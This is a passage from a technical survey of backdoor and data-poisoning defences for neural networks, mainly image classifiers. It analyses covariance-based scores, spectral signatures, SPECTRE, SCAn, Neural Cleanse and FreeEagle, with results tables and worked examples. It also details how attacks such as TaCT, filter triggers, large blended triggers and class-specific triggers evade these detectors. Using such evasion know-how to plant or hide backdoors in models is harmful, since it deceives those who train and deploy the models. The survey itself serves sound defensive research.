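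This procedure directly addresses the gap between fitted and fresh inputs, which must be closed for Xian and colleagues' guarantee on false alarms to hold. But a score can also pass the test because the smaller part has too few inputs to reveal a difference. The procedure also doesn't measure the power to detect triggered inputs. With ρ = 1, the score is the ordinary distance from the mean, which should pass the test easily but ignores the covariance. The defender therefore needs another reason to prefer ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.9, and has no triggered inputs on which to compare them.

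### Results with 1,000 clean images

Xian and colleagues call the resulting score the shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis (SCM) score. They tested it against ten image attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

They compared it with STRIP, an older detector that overlays other clean images on an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously constant. They also tried two simpler scores on the same representations, one based on Euclidean distance and one on mean absolute deviation. These are the AUROC values for eight of the attacks:

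| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, CIFAR-10 | SCM, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, GTSRB | Euclidean, GTSRB | SCM, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blended (faint picture) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic (varies by image) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
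| SSBA (varies by image) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| SIG (labels left correct) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| TaCT (works on some classes only) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

On the other two attacks, which aim to hide triggered representations among clean ones, SCM scored at least 0.87, with a top score of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.99 on the other. Across all ten attacks, SCM averaged 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on GTSRB, while STRIP averaged 0.69 and 0.66.

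The comparison with Euclidean distance is the most convincing evidence that estimating the covariance helps. Against SSBA on GTSRB, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.22, far below chance, so triggered signs were usually closer to the reference points than clean signs were. SCM reached 0.99 on the same attack. The trigger probably moved the signs in directions where clean signs hardly vary, and Euclidean distance doesn't account for how much clean signs vary in each direction.

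The paper's claim to improve on STRIP by "up to 300%" is harder to support. The largest gain over STRIP in these results is about 160%, from 0.33 to 0.87, and percentage gains mean little when the baseline is below chance.

On GTSRB, the results for TaCT and SIG are weak in practice. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs were bell-shaped with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 would catch about 19% of triggered signs at a false positive rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about 26%. SIG also succeeded on only about 80% of triggered inputs, so the attack may have failed on some of the signs that the detector missed.

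The level of shrinkage is part of the problem. Xian and colleagues say the AUROC varies only minimally with ρ, which is true of most attacks. On GTSRB, however, the AUROC falls from 0.77 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.67 at ρ = 0.6 for TaCT, and from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG. Values below 0.3 might do better still, but they did not report any for this dataset. Their test for similar scores led them to choose 0.5, which was too high for these two attacks.

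Other results suggest that the method works in more than one setting. When the poisoned fraction on CIFAR-10 varied between 0.3% and 5%, the AUROC barely changed for BadNets and Blended and ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 for WaNet. For another image classifier, VGG19, Xian and colleagues used a layer with 4,096 activations because their usual choice of layer has 25,088. The SCM score still beat the competing methods on every CIFAR-10 attack and most GTSRB attacks. On movie-review sentences, it beat STRIP, but the two simpler scores did better against one of the two attacks.

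### One cloud or one for each class

Xian and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to all classes, even though clean representations are likely to form several clusters. Pooling the classes can hide a trigger completely. Suppose that, along one direction, stop signs centre on −5 and speed-limit signs on +5, each with variance 1. If the two classes are equally common, the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 26. A stickered stop sign that lands at 0 is five standard deviations from both classes, so almost no clean sign falls there. But it sits exactly at the pooled mean, so its distance along this direction is zero and the detector scores it as perfectly typical.

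As the number of classes grows, differences between them can affect the pooled covariance in more directions, up to 9 for CIFAR-10 and 42 for GTSRB. This may partly explain why the GTSRB results are weaker, but Xian and colleagues did not compare their score with a version that separates the classes.

Such versions are standard in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the defender estimates a mean for each class and one shared covariance for the variation within classes. An input's score is its distance to the nearest class mean. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the same distances but measures how much they differ between classes, since an ordinary input should be much closer to one class mean than to the others.

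Estimating a separate mean for each class takes more data. With 43 classes, 1,000 clean signs provide only about 23 per class. Even if the defender knew the covariance exactly, errors in the estimated means would give fresh clean inputs an average squared distance of about 534, compared with 490 for the inputs used to estimate the means. The defender can't estimate a full covariance for each class, because 23 images vary along only 22 of the 512 directions. *MMDCP* (2025) compromises by estimating each class's variances but not its covariances. This needs far less data, but it ignores the correlations that helped the optimal detector in the earlier two-activation example.

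Sharing one covariance also assumes that all the clusters have the same bell-shaped spread. Müller and Hein found that this often fails for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The lengths of the representations varied much more, both within and between classes, than they would under a normal distribution. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, the score missed 58.2% of unusual images on one model and 31.3% on another, although the first model was the better classifier. Inputs with short representations tended to get low scores whether or not the inputs were ordinary. Rescaling every representation to length 1 before fitting consistently improved the results across 44 models.

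Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) were similarly cautious in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, finding that the same formula can work well on one model and fail on another. They compared the pooled distance, the class-based distance and a relative distance, which subtracts the pooled distance from the class-based one. The relative distance beat the class-based one in most settings. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), which introduced the relative distance, argued that directions with little information obscure the useful ones. In its example, the 120 directions with the largest variance separated unusual images from ordinary ones, and the rest mostly added noise.

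Yet Janiak and colleagues found a model for which the low-variance directions contributed most to detection. Shrinkage reduces the weight of these directions, so the right amount depends on which of these cases applies. If TaCT and SIG shift the representations of road signs mainly along low-variance directions, that would explain why they were easier to detect with less shrinkage, but a defender with only clean data can't check whether they do.

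These comparisons all used unusual images without triggers, so they show which assumptions about clean data tend to fail but don't measure how much a class-based score would help against backdoors. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) had already raised the same concern about backdoor detection. It called the Gaussian assumption in older detectors untenable for triggers that change from image to image, and used other statistics of the activations. But a score can still work when the assumption fails. SCM reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the Dynamic attack, whose trigger also changes from image to image, because it only needs triggered inputs to lie farther out than clean ones.

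Le and colleagues avoid the covariance problem with TED++. At each layer, TED++ compares an input with clean examples of a class and uses the distances between those examples to estimate how thick the class's cloud of activations is. If the input is too far from its nearest clean example, it gets the worst possible rank at that layer. Otherwise, its rank depends on how close it is compared with other clean examples. The detector then checks whether the input's sequence of ranks across layers resembles those of clean inputs. Because this method represents each input with one number per layer instead of hundreds of activations, a few dozen clean examples are much more useful.

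In the TED++ paper's own comparison, TED++ outperformed the next-best method by up to 14% in AUROC with five clean images per class. Its predecessor, TED, had an AUROC below 0.7 on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images. So whether a small clean sample is enough depends heavily on what the detector estimates from it.

### What the distance leaves out

The distance test loses power because it ignores the trigger's direction, and better estimates of the clean distribution can't restore that power. There is some evidence that such a direction exists in real networks. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports that poisoned inputs move in consistent directions in some layers, and uses those directions to push a triggered representation back until the model gives the correct answer.

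Yang and colleagues combine clean samples with an estimate of the direction. For each training image, their method finds the weighted average of clean representations from the same class that is closest to the image's own representation, then subtracts that average. Ideally, this removes ordinary variation, such as lighting, and leaves only what the clean images can't account for. A large remainder doesn't prove that an image is backdoored, because 30 clean images per class won't cover every harmless variation.

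The method therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It models the remainders as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift, which it estimates from the data. In classes where the shift is unusually strong, it scores each image by how far its remainder extends in the direction of the shift. Within this model, the score ranks images in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The model assumes equal variance in every direction, so the defender does not have to estimate a covariance matrix from 30 images. When computing the remainder of a clean image, the method leaves that image out of the fit.

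This recovers some of the information that the distance discards, but only for a defender who has a whole training set to inspect. If 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, the defender can estimate the direction of their shared shift from those 500 images. A defender who checks inputs one at a time has no such group to use.

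## Estimating the clean side from data that are already poisoned

A company that trains on poisoned third-party data has poisoned images mixed in with the clean ones. If the poisoned images make up a small share of the dataset and shift the representations consistently, the company may be able to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean representations from that dataset, without a trusted sample.

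There is a strong case for estimating the clean distribution from the poisoned data. Someone checking a trusted sample by eye can miss a faint trigger, and trusted samples are small, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class. The attacker also has to add enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that a one-pixel trigger worked on 63% of test images when they added 125 poisoned images to a class, but that the attack became ineffective when they added only around 64. Once the network has learned the trigger, the poisoned images probably have something in common in their representations.

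Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupted. Some of its algorithms are also guaranteed to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data accurately wherever the attacker puts the poisoned points, if the clean data are Gaussian and there are enough of them.

### How poison stretches the data

Let ε be the poisoned share of the training images that carry one label, such as "speed limit". It can be much larger than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. An attacker who adds 500 images to CIFAR-10, all with the same label, poisons about 1% of the dataset but about 9% of the target class.

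Suppose a share 1 − ε of the representations in the class are clean, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the remaining share ε are poisoned, with mean μ + v and covariance Σₚ. Statisticians call this mixture Huber contamination. Here v is the shift from genuine speed-limit signs to stickered stop signs, so it includes the difference between the two kinds of sign as well as the effect of the sticker. It therefore differs from the trigger shift t of the earlier Gaussian model.

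The mean of the mixture is μ + εv. Measured from there, the clean points are centred on −εv and the poisoned points on (1 − ε)v. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the square of its offset, weighted by its share:

(1 − ε)(Σ + ε²vvᵀ) + ε(Σₚ + (1 − ε)²vvᵀ).

The two terms in vvᵀ add up to ε(1 − ε), because ε²(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε). The covariance of the contaminated class is therefore

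(1 − ε)Σ + εΣₚ + ε(1 − ε)vvᵀ.

The last term increases the variance only along v. If 5% of the class is poisoned and v has length 10, the term adds 4.75 to that variance.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this stretch. The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset. For each class, the defender collects the representations, subtracts their mean, and computes the top singular direction u, which is the direction in which the centred points vary most. The outlier score of a representation z is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

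((z − z̄) · u)².

The defender then removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned images.

Tran and colleagues proved that this works when

‖v‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is below one half and σ² is at least as large as the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition, the stretch along v exceeds all ordinary variation by so much that u must lie within about 35 degrees of v. A threshold on the distance along u then exists that fewer than a share ε of the clean points exceed and that all but a share ε of the poisoned points exceed. The proof uses only means and variances, so neither group has to be Gaussian.

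The required shift grows as the poison becomes rarer, from about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 24.5σ when 1% is. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, and their finite-sample version uses 10 instead of 6.

On CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. For planes labelled as birds, the poison raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. In the main results, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 poisoned images. Even in the worst case, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same error. The method failed when they applied it directly to pixels, which suggests that the network has to amplify the trigger first.

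Hayase and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. With 250 poisoned images of trucks labelled as deer, the backdoor's success rate was 89% before removal and 88% after. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, so the method's success must depend heavily on details such as the trigger and the pair of classes. The method is still used as a component of larger systems. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines it with clustering to find suspicious samples, because some anomalous activation patterns may not be strong spectral outliers.

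### An example of whitening

The method struggles when clean data vary a lot in directions unrelated to the trigger. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, of which 50 (1%) are poisoned. The poison shifts representations by 15 in a direction where the clean variance is 1. In every other direction the clean variance is 100, and the poisoned points have the same spread as the clean ones.

A defender who knew the direction of the shift could catch all 50 poisoned images, since they lie 15 standard deviations from the clean mean. But the poison adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 225, or about 2.2, to the variance in that direction, bringing it to 3.2. That is far below the variance of 100 found in other directions, so the top singular direction is one of those, where poisoned and clean images look alike. The defender removes 75 images and on average catches fewer than one of the 50.

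If the defender knows the true clean covariance and uses it to whiten the data, the clean variance becomes 1 in every direction. The poisoned direction keeps its variance of 3.2, which is now the largest, and the 75 images with the highest scores include all 50 poisoned ones. Sampling noise is unlikely to change this result, because with 5,000 images and 512 activations the Marchenko-Pastur range for clean data ends at about 1.7.

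A defender without the clean covariance might whiten with the covariance of the whole class, poison included. That matrix already contains the 3.2, so whitening divides it away:

| | Variance along the shift | Variance in other directions | Poisoned images removed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 3.2 | 100 | About 1 |
| Whitening by the true clean covariance | 3.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Whitening by the contaminated covariance | 1 | 1 | About 1, since the top direction is arbitrary |

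The condition of Tran and colleagues doesn't hold in any of these cases. Even after whitening by the clean covariance, ‖v‖² is 225, below the 600 that the condition requires. The method can still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

After whitening with the contaminated covariance, the poisoned images still lie about 8 units from the mean along the shift, which adds about 68 to their squared Mahalanobis distance. With 512 activations and a false positive rate of 5%, a distance test would catch about two thirds of them, compared with nearly all under the true covariance.

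Making the shift longer hardly helps, because it also increases the estimated variance. However long the shift is, it adds at most (1 − ε)/ε to the squared distance. That limit is 99 when 1% of the class is poisoned and 19 when 5% is, while the squared distance of clean inputs has a standard deviation of 32. More poison therefore makes each poisoned image harder to find with this test.

### Estimating the covariance robustly

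The poison can't be detected from the variances in the last row of the table, but it can be detected from averages of higher powers. In the direction of the shift, 99% of the whitened points lie in a narrow cluster near zero and 1% lie about 8 units away. Their average fourth power is about 48, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. Robust estimators can use this kind of discrepancy to find directions in which the data can't be Gaussian, give less weight to the points responsible, and estimate the covariance again.

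Hayase and colleagues took their estimator from a 2017 paper in robust statistics. Given enough samples from a Gaussian distribution, with a share ε of them corrupted, the estimator's relative error in the covariance is of order ε log(1/ε) with probability at least 9/10. This bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions d. For ε = 1%, it is about 0.05 times an unknown constant. By contrast, the contaminated covariance in the example overstates one variance more than threefold.

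The number of samples required is a bigger problem than computing time, since newer algorithms take little longer than the ordinary calculation. The guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their literature review, Hayase and colleagues explain that about d samples are enough in principle, but the algorithm that achieved this takes exponential time. Practical algorithms need about d² samples, and a lower bound for a broad family of methods makes it unlikely that any fast algorithm can do much better. For d = 512, that means about 260,000 samples instead of about 500, before allowing for ε.

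No image class in these experiments is large enough. Hayase and colleagues used representations of 4,096 activations and 5,000 clean images per class. If the unknown constant is 1 and 5% of the class is poisoned, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion images. A defender with a trusted sample doesn't need that many, because they can use shrinkage on 1,000 images.

### SPECTRE step by step

SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues' detector, starts by reducing the number of dimensions. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the representations of the target class, and projects them onto their top k singular directions. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which cause errors in a robust estimator designed for Gaussian data. In one test, the detector failed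 completely with k = 60.

The defender next computes the robust mean and covariance of the projected data and uses them to whiten all the points, clean and poisoned. Any direction with a variance well above 1 is now suspicious.

The next step gives each point a quantum entropy (QUE) score. Let S be the covariance of the whitened data and s its largest eigenvalue. The score of a whitened point h is

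hᵀQh / tr Q, where Q = exp(β(S − I)/(s − 1)).

The matrix exponential gives each direction a weight that grows with its excess variance. When β = 0, all directions have equal weight, so the score is the squared length divided by k. As β grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used β = 4. In the whitening example with k = 20, the poisoned direction then has a weight of e⁴, about 55, and the other 19 directions have a weight of 1 each, so the poisoned direction accounts for about 74% of the total weight.

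The compromise, β = 4, protects against two kinds of failure. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while β = 4 left none. In another test, with about 62 poisoned images that shifted in three directions, scoring by squared length left 22 and β = 4 left 5.

Finally, the defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network.

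The defender can choose k and the target class for this procedure by running it for every class and every candidate k. After each run, the defender whitens the full class by the covariance of the images that remain and computes the average QUE score. Successful removal makes the poison stand out and raises the average, so the defender picks the class and k with the highest value. This rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average across the attacks and 87.1% in the worst case. Fixing k at 20 removed none of it in the worst case. The rule also found the correct target class for every attack that worked on more than 33% of inputs. With ten classes and k up to 100, the search takes up to 1,000 runs.

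Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on 15 combinations of trigger and number of poisoned images, using pixel and periodic triggers. After they removed the images SPECTRE flagged and retrained the network, the attacks succeeded on at most 0.4% of triggered images. When they used spectral signatures instead, the attacks succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images in 11 of the 15 tests. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests with attacks that leave the labels correct.

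To measure what robust estimation contributes, they repeated the experiment without whitening and with the ordinary, contaminated covariance. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
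| Periodic, shifts in two directions | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Periodic, shifts in two directions | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Labels left correct | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Across the 12 tests with pixel and periodic triggers in this comparison, the detector removed about 36% of the poison without whitening, 67% with ordinary whitening and 99% with robust whitening. Robust whitening's advantage was greatest when there was little poison.

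Ordinary whitening did better than one might expect from the worked example, probably because the QUE score also depends on length. The extra distance of a poisoned point is easier to see after projection to a few dozen dimensions than in 512 dimensions.

The robust estimator worked well here even though its guarantee probably didn't apply. With k = 20 and 5% poisoning, d²/ε² is still 160,000, far more than the 5,000 images in a class. The results also come from a single dataset, and the defender knew the number of poisoned images. In the more recent comparison by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE caught much less of the poison.

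### Why ordinary whitening can fail

A year later, *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave a theoretical justification for SPECTRE. The paper studies federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. It assumes that clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that the poisoned ones are more tightly clustered. Under these assumptions, robust whitening and filtering can provably reduce a poisoned share ε to about ε³, or to any higher power, if the shift is large enough and the sample is of order d²/ε³.

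Measured in units of the clean spread, the shift must exceed a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is below 1 and describes the spread of the poisoned points. This requirement grows only slowly as the poison becomes rarer. Between ε = 1% and ε = 0.1%, √log(1/ε) rises from 2.1 to 2.6, while the shift required by Tran and colleagues' condition rises from 24.5σ to 77σ. The constants differ, so only the growth rates can be compared directly.

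The paper also sketches a proof that robust estimation is necessary for this guarantee. In its counterexample, as in the whitening example, clean data vary widely in every direction except one, u, and all the poisoned points lie at a single location along u. Without whitening, the poisoned points lie near the centre of the data when projected onto the top direction. The filter then removes mostly clean points, so the poisoned share rises.

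Whitening by the contaminated covariance makes the variance equal in all directions, so u no longer stands out and the top direction is effectively random. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to u, so the filter again misses the poison. This argument applies only to filters that score points along the top direction, so it doesn't conflict with the 67% that ordinary whitening achieved with a different score.

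Filtering that works well in a single round may not be enough when training never stops. In the same paper, a version of SPECTRE filtered the clients' representations while the shared model was trained to recognize handwritten characters. With only 3% of clients malicious, the attack's success rate still approached 100% over 12,000 rounds, because a little poison got through in each round. To fix this, the researchers trained a second model on filtered data, stopped its training early, and used it whenever the main model predicted the target class, which kept the success rate at about 0.1% in this test.

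### Borrowing the covariance from other classes

An attacker who poisons one class leaves the others mostly intact, so a defender can also use those to learn what ordinary variation looks like. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, developed a detector called SCAn on this principle. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

z = m + e,

where m is the identity of the class, such as a particular person's face, and e is variation, such as pose, lighting or expression. The main assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same way whoever they are, so the faces of one person carry information about how another person's photographs should vary.

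SCAn models the identity and variation parts of each representation as Gaussian, with one covariance for differences between classes and another, shared by all classes, for variation within them. Neither part is directly observable, so SCAn fits the model by expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the two covariances, uses them to estimate both parts of each representation, and then updates the covariances from those estimates. It repeats the estimation and update steps until the estimates converge.

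After estimating the shared within-class covariance, SCAn tests whether each class is better described as one group or two. It assigns the images to two groups at random, estimates the centre of each, and reassigns every image according to a weighted sum of its activations. The weights are the inverse of the shared covariance times the difference between the centres, as in the optimal rule for separating two Gaussian clouds. SCAn re-estimates the centres and reassigns the images until the groups stop changing. It then adds up how much closer the images are, in squared Mahalanobis distance, to the centre of their own group than to the centre of the whole class.

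This total is a likelihood-ratio statistic, but even a clean class scores well above zero. Splitting a Gaussian cloud of 5,000 points through the middle reduces the total squared distance by about 3,200, while separating the 50 poisoned images in the whitening example would reduce it by about 11,100. SCAn therefore compares classes with one another and flags any whose score is far from the median.

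Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against their own attack, TaCT. Its trigger works only on certain classes, and its poisoned representations overlap with clean ones in a two-dimensional projection. On GTSRB, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the attacked classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes, compared with 95.3% for Neural Cleanse and 77.5% for Activation Clustering, which splits each class into two clusters without a shared covariance. Tang and colleagues designed TaCT to defeat earlier detectors, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on other attacks. Against ordinary triggers, Activation Clustering did as well as SCAn.

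SCAn uses clean data only to fit the two covariances. The main experiments used a clean set equal to 10% of the dataset, but 0.3% was still enough to separate the target class. SCAn also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned, so a defender might be able to use a sample that hasn't been checked very carefully. SCAn needs more clean data when the attacker uses more triggers. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes when there were eight or more triggers with different targets, while 18% was enough to handle attacks on 21 of the 43 road-sign classes.

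The assumption of equal spread also has a drawback. It leaves SCAn to rely on the difference between the two means, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *PiDAn*. They argue that SCAn and spectral signatures may both perform poorly when the representations don't form clear clusters.

### What these methods require

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need no trusted samples, but both need an estimate of how many samples are poisoned. Suppose a defender removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned images expected in a class. If the defender expects 125 and there are 500, removing 188 images leaves at least 312 poisoned ones. In experiments by Hayase and colleagues, 250 were enough for a one-pixel trigger to succeed 89% of the time. If the defender expects 500 and there are 125, at least 625 of the 750 removed images are clean. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE is not sensitive to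 the exact number removed, but both methods discard clean images when there was no attack.

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn treat the target class differently. The spectral signatures method removes images from every class, so it doesn't need to identify the target. With ten classes and an upper bound of 500 poisoned images, it discards 7,500 images, or about 15% of CIFAR-10's training set, to remove at most 500 poisoned ones. SPECTRE's selection rule returns only the highest-scoring class, so it would miss a second target class. SCAn tests all classes and can flag several, but its comparison with the median assumes that most classes are clean.

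All of these estimates also require most of the data to be clean, and for spectral signatures and SPECTRE this must hold within the class. A small share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. In the GTSRB experiments of Tang and colleagues, 800 attack images made up 2% of the training set. An average class has about 930 images, so the attack images would be about 46% of an average target class and more than half of a small one. If most of a class is poisoned, a robust estimator may treat the poison as the normal data and the clean images as outliers.

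A small group of clean images can cause the same statistical pattern as poison. If 1% of the genuine speed-limit signs were photographed at night, and darkness shifts their representations consistently, they add the same term ε(1 − ε)vvᵀ to the covariance. Tran and colleagues tested a related case by merging cats and dogs into one class, and their method still removed nearly all the poison. But the two animals were equally common, so the test didn't cover a small group of unusual clean images. If a defender removes such a group, the model may fail to recognize signs at night.

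## Recovering the unknown trigger from the model

A suspect model gives a defender evidence about the trigger, even if the defender has never seen a triggered input. The attack works only if the network responds to the trigger, so training must have encoded that response in the weights. An attacker can delete the poisoned images and keep the trigger secret until the attack, but the delivered model must still contain the backdoor.

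A defender who holds the road-sign model can also experiment by pasting any pattern onto any picture and seeing what the model does. A detector that checks inputs one at a time has to wait for a triggered one to arrive. Even a rough estimate of the trigger would help, as the Gaussian example showed.

These are the main arguments for trigger inversion, the search for an input change that acts as a trigger. The standard example is Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019).

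### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Suppose someone wants a model to classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign, using the same change to every picture. If the model was trained honestly, they would probably have to paint over much of each picture, but if it has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, they only need to add the sticker. The smallest change that forces the target class in a backdoored model therefore can't be larger than the trigger, which attackers usually keep small to avoid attention.

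Neural Cleanse describes a change by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The changed picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1, the pixel takes the colour of the pattern. Values in between mix the two. For each class y, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

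ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's output, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives class y a high probability. The size of the change, |m|, is the sum of the mask over all pixels, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the change forces class y on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

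The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search runs once for every class and produces one mask each time. If an outlier rule flags one mask as much smaller than the rest, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and that the mask's class is the target. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, each search took about 14.6 seconds, and searching all the classes took 5.2 hours.

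Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. It flagged all six and none of their clean counterparts. In four of the models, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the picture, and the recovered trigger appeared in the same place. The recovered triggers were smaller than the planted ones because the penalty removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. A 16-pixel square in the road-sign model was recovered with a size of 14.7, and a 576-pixel square in one of the face models was recovered with a size of 171.

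A recovered trigger can also help detect triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered trigger, and flagged any input that activated those neurons strongly. At a false positive rate of 5%, this filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered inputs on the four models whose triggers were white squares. Like the optimal rule for two Gaussian clouds, the filter adds up the activations that the trigger changes, but it doesn't use their covariance.

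### Comparison with a generalised likelihood ratio test

The distance test came from replacing the unknown trigger t in the likelihood ratio with its best-fitting value. Statisticians call this a generalised likelihood ratio test. It becomes much stronger when several inputs share a trigger. Suppose a defender has n inputs, and either all of them carry the same trigger or none do. In the Gaussian model with a clean mean of zero, the best-fitting t is the average z̄ of their representations, and the log ratio is

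(n/2) z̄ᵀΣ⁻¹z̄.

With 512 activations, D = 4 and α = 5%, the power rises from about 13% with one input to more than 99% with ten.

Neural Cleanse resembles this test because it also replaces an unknown trigger with the best-fitting one. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so minimising it is a form of maximum likelihood, and its size penalty acts like a prior belief that triggers are small.

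But the statistical test and Neural Cleanse maximise different probabilities. The test uses the probability of data the defender has observed, and a defender who inspects a model has no triggered data. Neural Cleanse uses the probability the model assigns to a class on pictures the defender has edited. Its search therefore finds the small change that most affects the model's output, whether or not an attacker used it.

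The procedures also differ when there is no backdoor. In the Gaussian test, the best-fitting shift is then close to zero apart from sampling noise, and the statistic follows a known distribution, so the defender can calculate a threshold. Neural Cleanse still returns a trigger for every class of a clean model, and each trigger works on more than 99% of pictures because the search adjusts λ until it does. The success rate therefore can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The defender has to rely on the trigger's size, and no theorem gives the range of sizes to expect from a clean model.

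### Triggers that the size penalty misses

A large trigger can produce a mask as large as those of the other classes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel images of road signs, detection failed once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must change for the model to assign it to a clean class. It was 18% for handwritten digits, which have ten classes, and 39% for the face model, which has 1,283 classes.

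By this measure, a faint picture blended over the whole image is also large. On a road sign of 1,024 pixels, a blend with 20% opacity has a mask size of about 205, compared with 196 for the 14-by-14 square. But Fu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every road-sign model with such a trigger, and between 68% and 90% of the models on three other datasets. The search probably found a smaller part of the blended picture that was enough to activate the backdoor. The size of the planted trigger is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the recovered one.

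Filter triggers are harder to recover because a mask and a pattern can't reproduce them. A negative filter, for example, turns light pixels dark and dark pixels light, but a mask can only fade or cover the original picture. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse detected 13% to 51% of models with filter triggers.

Neural Cleanse did even worse against triggers that work on only some classes. If a sticker changes how a model classifies stop signs but not warning signs, a search over pictures from all classes has to find a change that also works on warning signs, which the backdoor doesn't affect. Fu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse caught at most 33% of such models in any setting they tried, and none on one dataset. They were comparing it with their own detector, but Wang and colleagues had already predicted this weakness and proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately.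 This worked on a digit model with one such backdoor, but for 43 classes of road sign it would take 1,806 searches instead of 43.

### Searching without clean pictures

Fu and colleagues designed the detector FreeEagle for platforms without clean data. It searches for an internal representation instead of an image. The defender cuts the network at a middle layer and keeps the later part. For each class, gradient descent then finds an artificial representation that this part confidently assigns to the class. The objective again combines a classification loss with a size penalty, which now applies to the activations.

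FreeEagle then examines the probabilities that the network assigns to the other classes for each artificial representation. In a backdoored network, the later layers have to let the trigger override the features of ordinary signs. Fu and colleagues argue that this makes those layers slightly favor the target class in general. For the artificial stop sign, the network might give "speed limit" a probability of 0.01 and every other wrong class 0.00001. If the representations of many classes give unusually high probabilities for the same wrong class, the defender suspects a backdoor.

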